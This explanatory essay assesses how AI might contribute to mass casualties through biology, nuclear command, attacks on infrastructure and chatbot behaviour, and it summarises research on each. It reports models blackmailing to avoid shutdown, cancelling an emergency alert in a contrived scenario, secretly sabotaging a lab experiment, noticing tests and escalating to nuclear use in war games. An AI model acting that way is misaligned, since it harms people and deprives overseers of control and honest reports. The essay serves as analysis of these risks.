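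Anthropic only partly blocked this work. It banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and began sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude later helped edit papers from the same chikungunya research. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape the immune system. In the bird flu case, the filters did restrict the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. One company's refusals are evidently a limited barrier when customers can disguise themselves or use another company's models.

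Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* describes the users as "bad actors". Anthropic describes the people in the biology cases as working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help others recognise a natural threat early, but it can also create a threat, by accident or on purpose. Researchers who mean no harm can still contribute to a weapons programme. In the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme, thousands of researchers worked towards biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

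Anthropic withheld the names, countries and most of the biology, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Nobody can tell from these cases how much the AI contributed, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. The laboratory trials tested beginners, but the people Anthropic worried about were trained scientists backed by institutions. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps such scientists with dangerous work.

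### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Language models have since done about as well as that on the test. The experts also thought that DNA screening and AI safeguards could bring the risk almost back to 0.3 per cent, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

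A good test score may not mean much help in the lab, so we can't conclude that the risk is now 1.5 per cent. The institute later surveyed 77 people about the Boston trial before its results came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12 per cent of participants would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 per cent. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

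The respondents also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent of the AI group finished, compared with 5 per cent of the group without AI. But their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

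The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the 2028 risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as high. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so bioterrorism accounts for only part of the baseline risk.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attacks by individuals acting alone. It estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most years would have no such epidemic, and a severe one could kill far more than the average. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, also with high uncertainty.

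A 1 per cent yearly risk amounts to about 10 per cent over a decade if nothing changes. A government that spends money on protection against once-in-a-century floods has at least as much reason to spend it on this risk. Britain has begun to do so with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

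### From mass death to extinction

These forecasts are about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, or about one in 83,000 of the world's population. A global catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of people would cause more than 8,000 times as many deaths. Evidence that AI makes the smaller event more likely is only weak evidence about the larger one, because attackers would need a far more dangerous disease and would have to overcome the response of the whole world.

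Human extinction would be even harder to cause. The bird flu viruses that Anthropic's user was studying have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently between people. If someone made a version that did, and it infected everyone on Earth and still killed half of them, it would be the worst disaster in history, but more than four billion people would survive. RAND calculated that a disease would have to kill much closer to 100 per cent of people to cause extinction, and in practice people would also try to avoid catching it.

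Few attackers would want human extinction, because a state or terrorist group with a goal needs its own side to survive. Extinction would require people who want everyone dead, including themselves, and who have the skill, the patience and probably several diseases. Such people may exist, but they are rarer than people willing to kill thousands, and AI that supplies knowledge doesn't increase their number. Gulf News points out that humans still oversaw and carried out the biological attack in RAND's scenario. An AI that pursued the attack for its own reasons could keep looking for survivors, but it would first have to escape human control.

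In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than specialists in biological risk for both catastrophe and extinction this century. The exception was catastrophe from a natural disease, for which the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the specialists' was 0.85 per cent. The two groups came closest on natural diseases, where forecasters have some history to guide them.

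## Nuclear weapons, power grids and hospitals

An AI system could contribute to mass deaths through nuclear weapons, or through the power grids and hospital computers that keep millions of people alive, without building anything new. It would only have to gain access to these systems or influence the people who run them. By contrast, someone who wants to kill with a disease has to make it first.

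Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), thinks AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term. But AI could contribute to the use of existing weapons in three ways. It could give the people in charge a false warning or bad advice, speed up or confuse a crisis between nuclear powers, or help an intruder break into the systems that control the weapons.

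### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors, which were designed to detect the glare of rocket engines.

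The Federation of American Scientists credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear catastrophe. That may be too strong, because he couldn't launch anything himself. A counterattack would have required his superiors to believe the warning and the country's leaders to order a launch while their radars still showed no missiles. But he stopped the false report at the first stage, so frightened leaders never had to judge it.

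Better software might have recognised the sunlight. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. But a more reliable system can also make officers less likely to catch its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten false alarms a decade and officers reject 99 per cent of them, so that on average 0.1 a decade get past them. An AI system then cuts the false alarms to one a decade, but officers who have hardly ever seen it fail reject only 80 per cent, so 0.2 a decade get past them, twice as many as before. Nobody knows how often a real officer would overrule a system that is nearly always right.

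The Federation of American Scientists also warns that analysts may lose the skill to judge the evidence themselves, and that they often can't trace how an AI system reached its conclusion. Petrov, by contrast, knew which sensors had raised the alarm and which had not.

AI support for nuclear decisions is also hard to test, because there are few, if any, real cases of its use in a crisis. Developers have to rely on simulations and exercises, which include only the problems somebody thought of. Those might not have included sunlight reflecting off clouds, which a Soviet warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983.

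### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on games with eight nations, all played by the same model. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each of five models played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack.

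In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, where language models played nations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear actions made up at most 0.21 per cent of all actions. But GPT-3.5's nations took nearly 600 actions in an average game, so they averaged about 1.2 nuclear actions per game even when the game began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date.

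In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a more detailed crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for a battlefield. In 76 per cent, the players threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys a country. No model withdrew or made concessions.

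All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models, but with one it escalated much further and won 75 per cent of its games.

This is weak evidence about what states would do. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so players had a good reason to escalate. Their decisions also put no one's family at risk. In a real crisis, presidents consult advisers and rely on officers who may object, and no government is known to let a language model decide. Rivera and colleagues report that people tend to be more cautious than language models in similar war games. Payne calls the scenarios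 deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

The models look less warlike when asked a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios and 75 scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model that chose to use the weapons most often did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

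Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent arises because the first figure is a share of decisions and the second is a share of games. An average game in Payne's tournament had two players and about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rules, the deadlines and the differences between models probably account for much of the rest of the gap. A low rate per decision is not very reassuring if a crisis involves many decisions.

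These experiments are better evidence about the advice a model might give. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. An official who asks once would not know that the next answer might be different. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding a few sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. Nobody can score the answers as right or wrong, because the questions have no agreed solution.

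### Less time and more confusion

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without advising anyone about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists considers shorter decision time the most important way current AI affects stability between nuclear powers. If software detects threats and proposes responses within seconds, leaders may feel they have to act just as quickly. They may then consult fewer people and check less, and each side may worry that the other will interpret a pause as weakness.

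AI could plausibly shorten a nuclear crisis, but it could also give leaders more time to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so if an AI system analyses a warning in one minute instead of six, the president gains five minutes to think. Whether AI shortens a crisis depends on what leaders do with the extra time, and there is little evidence about that.

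Confusion over targets may be a more specific danger, because some radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An army that destroys one of them in a conventional war may appear to its opponent to be preparing a nuclear strike. A campaign as fast as the AI-assisted American strikes on Iran would leave a nuclear-armed country very little time to work out which losses were part of a conventional attack. False videos or messages could make this worse, especially if they confirmed what leaders already feared.

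A rule that only a human may launch nuclear weapons does not prevent these scenarios, because in them a human launches the weapons for reasons that seem good at the time.

### Breaking in

Nuclear facilities have protections that would make it harder for an AI to take over the missiles, as many people picture. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN that these facilities are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet, and that engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. In the story, published by Scripps News, she points out that the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

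Stuxnet supports her point, since even its makers needed physical access. But it also shows that a determined attacker can cross an air gap with a person's help, and an AI might trick or pay someone to provide that help. Crossing the gap would still not launch a missile, because in the United States a launch order must include the president's authentication codes, and crews have to carry it out.

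RAND's researchers concluded that, because of strict safeguards, AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons. According to Gulf News, they added that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

An intruder who fed false data into a warning system might do harm without reaching any launch controls. The professor quoted by AFP had this in mind when he suggested that AI could trick people into nuclear war. The main defence would then be someone in Petrov's position, but the false data would be designed to look convincing, unlike the random error Petrov faced.

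Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, complains that "precious few AI people" know or even worry about nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI increases some of the risks but thinks the real danger is still the weapons themselves. If he is right, fewer warheads and slower launch procedures would reduce the danger from all three routes and from human error.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

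Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, made such a commitment in November 2024. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new wording covers more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control".

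Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen that week and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no limits on weapons.

None of these promises specifies what the human must know or how much time they must have to decide. A president could give the order personally after seeing only an AI system's summary of the warning and its list of options. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. These could include requiring confirmation from a second type of sensor that the AI doesn't process, or holding regular drills in which officers work without the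 AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, wants every nuclear-armed country to review how its systems could fail now that AI is entering them.

States also have a reason to break the promise. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a strike that invites the destruction of the leader's own country. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt, but it also removes any chance for someone like Petrov to stop the strike.

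### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years and causing harvests to fail. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled this in *Nature Food* for six wars of different sizes. In the smallest, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and a further 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In a larger war between the same countries, with 500 weapons, each more powerful, the explosions kill 164 million people and about 2.5 billion run out of food.

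A war between the United States and Russia would be even worse. It would kill 360 million people directly and leave more than five billion without food. About 15 people would starve for every one the explosions killed, and many of those who starved would live in countries that took no part in the war.

These estimates depend heavily on how much soot rises into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war like the smallest in the study and found that much less soot would get that high. Xia and colleagues also assumed that international trade in food would stop, which is likely but not certain. Even a fraction of their figures would be a global catastrophe, though probably not extinction, as RAND also found.

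### From an intrusion to an outage

An attack on a power grid or hospital can kill people only if the attacker gets in, the service stops, and it stays off until the people who depend on it run out of alternatives. The best evidence about AI concerns the first step, getting in.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. To finish that often, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time. If it succeeded at each step 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all 32 in only about 3 per cent of attempts.

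AISI's network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also an office network, and controlling a company's email does not give an attacker control of its power stations. AISI built a separate seven-step test for industrial control systems. Models released up to February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average, but by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished this test too in some attempts. This is fast progress on the stage that had seemed hardest for AI, though the target was still undefended.

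OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI restricted the full capability to a small group of testers. The designation is the company's judgement of what its model can do and is not a forecast of how many attacks will follow. But AI agents did break into several real organisations in 2026, during tests that went wrong.

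The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over" the internet with a botnet, a network of infected computers that work together. Gulf News reports that he spoke of damage in the billions of dollars, and that some experts think it far-fetched that bots could take over the entire internet because it is so divided. Financial damage is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which did not involve AI, cost more than $10 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but nobody has established that it killed anyone.

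Hackers have also cut off electricity, leaving about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine without power in December 2015. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. Modern grids have fewer people who can do that, and attackers might damage equipment that takes months to replace. Still, the Ukrainian case shows that even a completely successful intrusion may cause only a short outage.

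### From an outage to deaths

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence that computer attacks kill people. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them, so hospital staff may lose access to patient records, test results and scheduling. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals that suffered such attacks with others that did not. Normally about three in every 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay, but about four in 100 died among those already in hospital when an attack began. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

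The true total is probably higher, because their estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulance had to take them further away. But the estimate is a statistical comparison and can't identify which patients would have lived. By contrast, researchers who studied the 2017 WannaCry attack found that affected English hospitals admitted fewer patients but had no measurable increase in deaths.

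Investigators can sometimes connect a single death to a cyberattack. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among several contributing factors. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city, but German prosecutors found that she would probably have died anyway.

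Power failures can kill many more people because they affect everyone in a region at once. In February 2021, extreme cold froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with the normal number for the time of year and estimated that the storm had killed around 700 people, with a range of 426 to 978. Both figures include some people the storm would have killed even without the power failures.

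The failure of the Texas grid gives some idea of what an attack might do, although no attack caused it. At the death rate in the higher estimate, a similar failure across the whole United States in similar weather would have killed about 8,000 people. The number would be much lower in mild weather. It could be far higher if the power stayed off for months, because water, fuel and food supplies all depend on electricity. The operator of the Texas grid said the grid had come within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted months.

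There is no good estimate of how many people would die in a long nationwide blackout. People who warn about attacks on the grid sometimes claim that a year without electricity would kill 90 per cent of Americans. That figure became prominent at a congressional hearing in 2008, when a congressman quoted it from a novel and the chairman of an official commission replied that it was in the correct range. The chairman also said he had no data to support the number, because no country of that size had ever lost its infrastructure.

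### Two very different scales

| Event | Deaths | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Synnovis attack, London, 2024 | 1, with several causes | Hospital investigation |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42–67 Medicare patients | Statistical comparison |
| Texas power failure, 2021 | 246 officially, perhaps 700 | Official count; excess deaths |
| Small India–Pakistan nuclear war | 27 million at once, 255 million more without food | Model |
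| US–Russia nuclear war | 360 million at once, over 5 billion more without food | Model |

The largest number in this table is about seven million times the estimate for Texas. Attacks on infrastructure could plausibly cause mass-casualty events, but they would have to become enormously more destructive to compare with a nuclear war, so they don't explain well how AI could kill a billion people.

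Attacks on hospitals are much easier to attempt. Criminals already carry them out every year, and AI could increase the number. If it doubled the attacks and nothing else changed, the American estimate would rise to roughly 84 to 134 deaths over six years. Evidence is lacking on what would happen if many hospitals were attacked at once. A hospital that loses its computers sends patients to neighbouring hospitals, but that would not work if every hospital in the region had the same problem. Researchers have measured AI's skill on simulated networks and counted deaths from local failures, but nobody has shown that AI can cause a wide outage that lasts for weeks against defenders who also use AI.

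Scientists agree that a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, though they disagree about the soot it would produce. The evidence is weakest on how such a war would start, because scientists can't measure how much AI changes the chance of one. The war games don't provide an estimate, and the 1983 false alarm shows only that people can notice when a machine is wrong.

An attack on infrastructure might also start a war, possibly a nuclear one. A government whose power grid fails during a crisis may not know who caused the failure or whether a military attack will follow. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", and its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure.

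## What chatbots say and do when lives are at stake

Language models also produce alarming answers outside war games. People post screenshots in which a chatbot threatens someone, explains how it would end humanity or ranks groups of people by worth, and readers often take the text as evidence of what AI really wants. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini wrote "please die" to a Michigan student who wanted help with homework about ageing. Google called the reply nonsensical.

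Such a screenshot proves at most that a model once produced those words. It may leave out what the user typed earlier, and it can't show how often the model answers that way or how the model would act if someone's life were at stake.

### How a chatbot comes to threaten people

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which words could come next and picking one. The prompt, the text it has to continue, therefore strongly influences the answer. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how AI could make people extinct. ChatGPT listed five ways, including engineered diseases and autonomous warfare, and Cribb notes that they agree fairly well with what leading experts have published. The answer also included "Nobody knows" about how likely extinction is. Cribb's headline presents this summary of human opinion, written at his request, as the machine's own thinking.

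Users can also ask a model to play a rogue computer, and it will produce threats because such characters make them in stories. Sometimes the situation suggests the role without anyone asking for it. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that Anthropic traces some of its models' bad behaviour to science fiction in their training text.

Experimental evidence supports this explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is good evidence that the text caused the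 differences in behaviour, though commercial models are much larger.

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test that made 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. Many more of the requests got a harmful answer when they were repeated than when they were made once, though some took 10,000 or more attempts.

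Finally, people select what they share. A user who gets a hundred dull replies and one threat will post the threat.

### One reply in 10,000

Suppose a model gives a shocking reply in one conversation out of 10,000 on average, and that each conversation carries the same independent risk. If ε is that risk and *n* the number of conversations, then:

P(at least one shocking reply) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each conversation has a probability ε = 0.0001 of producing a shocking reply, a million conversations would produce 100 such replies on average, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. With 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one would be 63 per cent. A tester who ran only 1,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

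If a model answers a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, the probability of at least one harmful answer that day is about 63 per cent. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses this example but gives the probability as about 1, which is the average number of harmful answers per day. The two figures differ because some days would have several harmful answers and others none.

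In the 1-in-10,000 example, the 100 shocking replies would come with 999,900 ordinary ones. A model that misbehaved in one conversation out of 100 would also produce a viral screenshot, so people can't tell from the screenshot alone which model produced it. To judge a model's usual conduct, people need to know how many times someone tried and what they asked.

A rare bad reply is much more serious when software acts on it. If the same model passed on emergency calls and wrongly cancelled one in 10,000, 100 people would get no help in every million calls. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to anticipate such failures. The method estimates how likely each test prompt is to trigger the behaviour, then uses the riskiest prompts to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. It does not assume that every conversation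 is equally risky, because that is rarely true.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

A better way to study a model's preferences is to ask it thousands of questions and analyse all the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which "state of the world" it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because models may favour whichever comes first.

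The researchers then gave every outcome a utility, a score that is higher the more the model prefers the outcome. Each score has an average μ and some random variation σ, and the chance that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal. For lives, each country has its own curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, fitted to the scores for different numbers of people saved. The "exchange rate" between two countries compares the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal scores.

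GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American lives, and the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The answers were too consistent to be just noise, since the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and yet C to A in less than 1 per cent of the cases where that could happen.

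A fairly mild preference can produce a ratio of ten to one, even though the ratio sounds like a willingness to let nine extra people die. In an invented example, *a* is 0.5 for both countries, σ is 1, and the Japanese curve lies 1.15 higher. The model would then pick one Japanese life over one American life about 79 per cent of the time. Going from one American life to ten raises the score by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, which closes the gap and makes the exchange rate ten to one. The curve flattens as the numbers grow, so it takes many additional lives to make up a moderate gap.

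Critics soon showed that these results depended on how the question was asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer. The original question also left unclear whether the people in the rejected option would die. When one critic reran the test and stated that they would, the number of American lives GPT-4o treated as equal to one Japanese life fell from about 6.2 to 1.7.

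*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 outcomes. It posed the same choices as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, so the models still ranked saving a life above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across these contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Rankings within the human life category were among the least stable.

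When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers ranked preventing a change to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. They did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings, which included a Reddit post. A headline based on only one of these tasks could therefore have been frightening or reassuring, depending on the task.

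The 2.47-fold difference is between the two most extreme of five settings, and the average difference between two settings was about 1.55-fold. A ten-to-one bias that shrank by a factor of 2.47 would still be about four to one. Some biases can therefore survive a change of task, but a single precise exchange rate for a model is meaningless because the rate varies with the task.

### Preferences that don't affect the work

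A model could have consistent preferences about lives and still not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that the preferences were consistent, as the fitted scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. The prompt said that the work was for a competition and that, if it won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of a group the model had ranked high or low. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been offered. Work for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, hardly distinguishable from chance.

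When directly asked for more effort, the models produced work that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with their work under the normal prompt, so they could do better. They also did worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

This is good evidence that a model's ranking of nationalities doesn't drive everything it does. It is less reassuring about a model that decides whom to treat. That task is to rank people, so a preference for Japanese lives could affect the result, whereas it has no obvious way to affect an essay.

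### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models do when they have tools and a reason to use them against someone. In its best-known scenario, a model could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

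In another scene, described by Lawfare, the model monitored a fictional company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it classified as unimportant. An executive who was about to shut the model down became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and an automatic call for help had to pass through the model. VentureBeat adds that the option to cancel was meant for drills. The software developer Willison wrote that most of the models would cancel the call, but this doesn't show how often any one model did so.

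Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers designed a scenario in which one man's death would save the model from replacement, a coincidence that is unlikely to occur often in real emergency systems. But they didn't tell the models to kill anyone. Instructions such as "do not jeopardize human safety" reduced the harmful behaviour in the tests but didn't end it, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*.

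The experiment shows that the safety training of 2025 did not reliably prevent a model from letting someone die. It doesn't support Lawfare's broader conclusion that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" when their survival or goals are at stake, because the researchers searched for a situation in which models fail, and their results don't show how models behave in all other situations.

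The models may have been continuing a familiar story in which a cornered computer turns on its makers. The Next Web (2026) replies that a model merely playing an evil AI produces the same output and does the same harm. That is true for the man in the server room, but the explanation still matters for prevention because developers can change the stories they train models on.

### Newer models and the problem of recognised tests

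Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in every run of the test. The company attributes earlier models' blackmail mainly to what they learned from their initial training text. The safety training those models then received consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which they had no tools.

Training the model on scenarios much like the test cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a small fraction of the material. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

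A perfect score on a famous test could also mean that a model has read about the test. That can't explain the first perfect score, Haiku 4.5's, because Anthropic says the model went through its initial training before the blackmail study came out. Later models may well have read about it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scene and a corporate espionage scene on models from several developers. The models refused to leak files and refused to blackmail, although some of their answers to the blackmail scene hit a length limit before they finished. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder scenes that fewer people have seen.

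Neither rerun covered the server room scenario, so they don't show how often a 2026 model would cancel the alert. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose "catastrophic autonomous action".

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by placing 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory and giving them reason to object to its next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models did so once in 220 combined runs, though many openly changed or blocked the work without permission.

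Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that it might be in a test. It did so in 12 of its 20 runs, while no model from outside Google did so more than twice. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspicion affected its behaviour. A model might also recognise a test without writing that it has.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, because its training has rewarded good behaviour in tests, or worse, because it treats the scene as fiction. Small samples add to the uncertainty. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 16 per cent, by the method Lynch and colleagues used for their margins of error.

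### Using language models to decide who gets help

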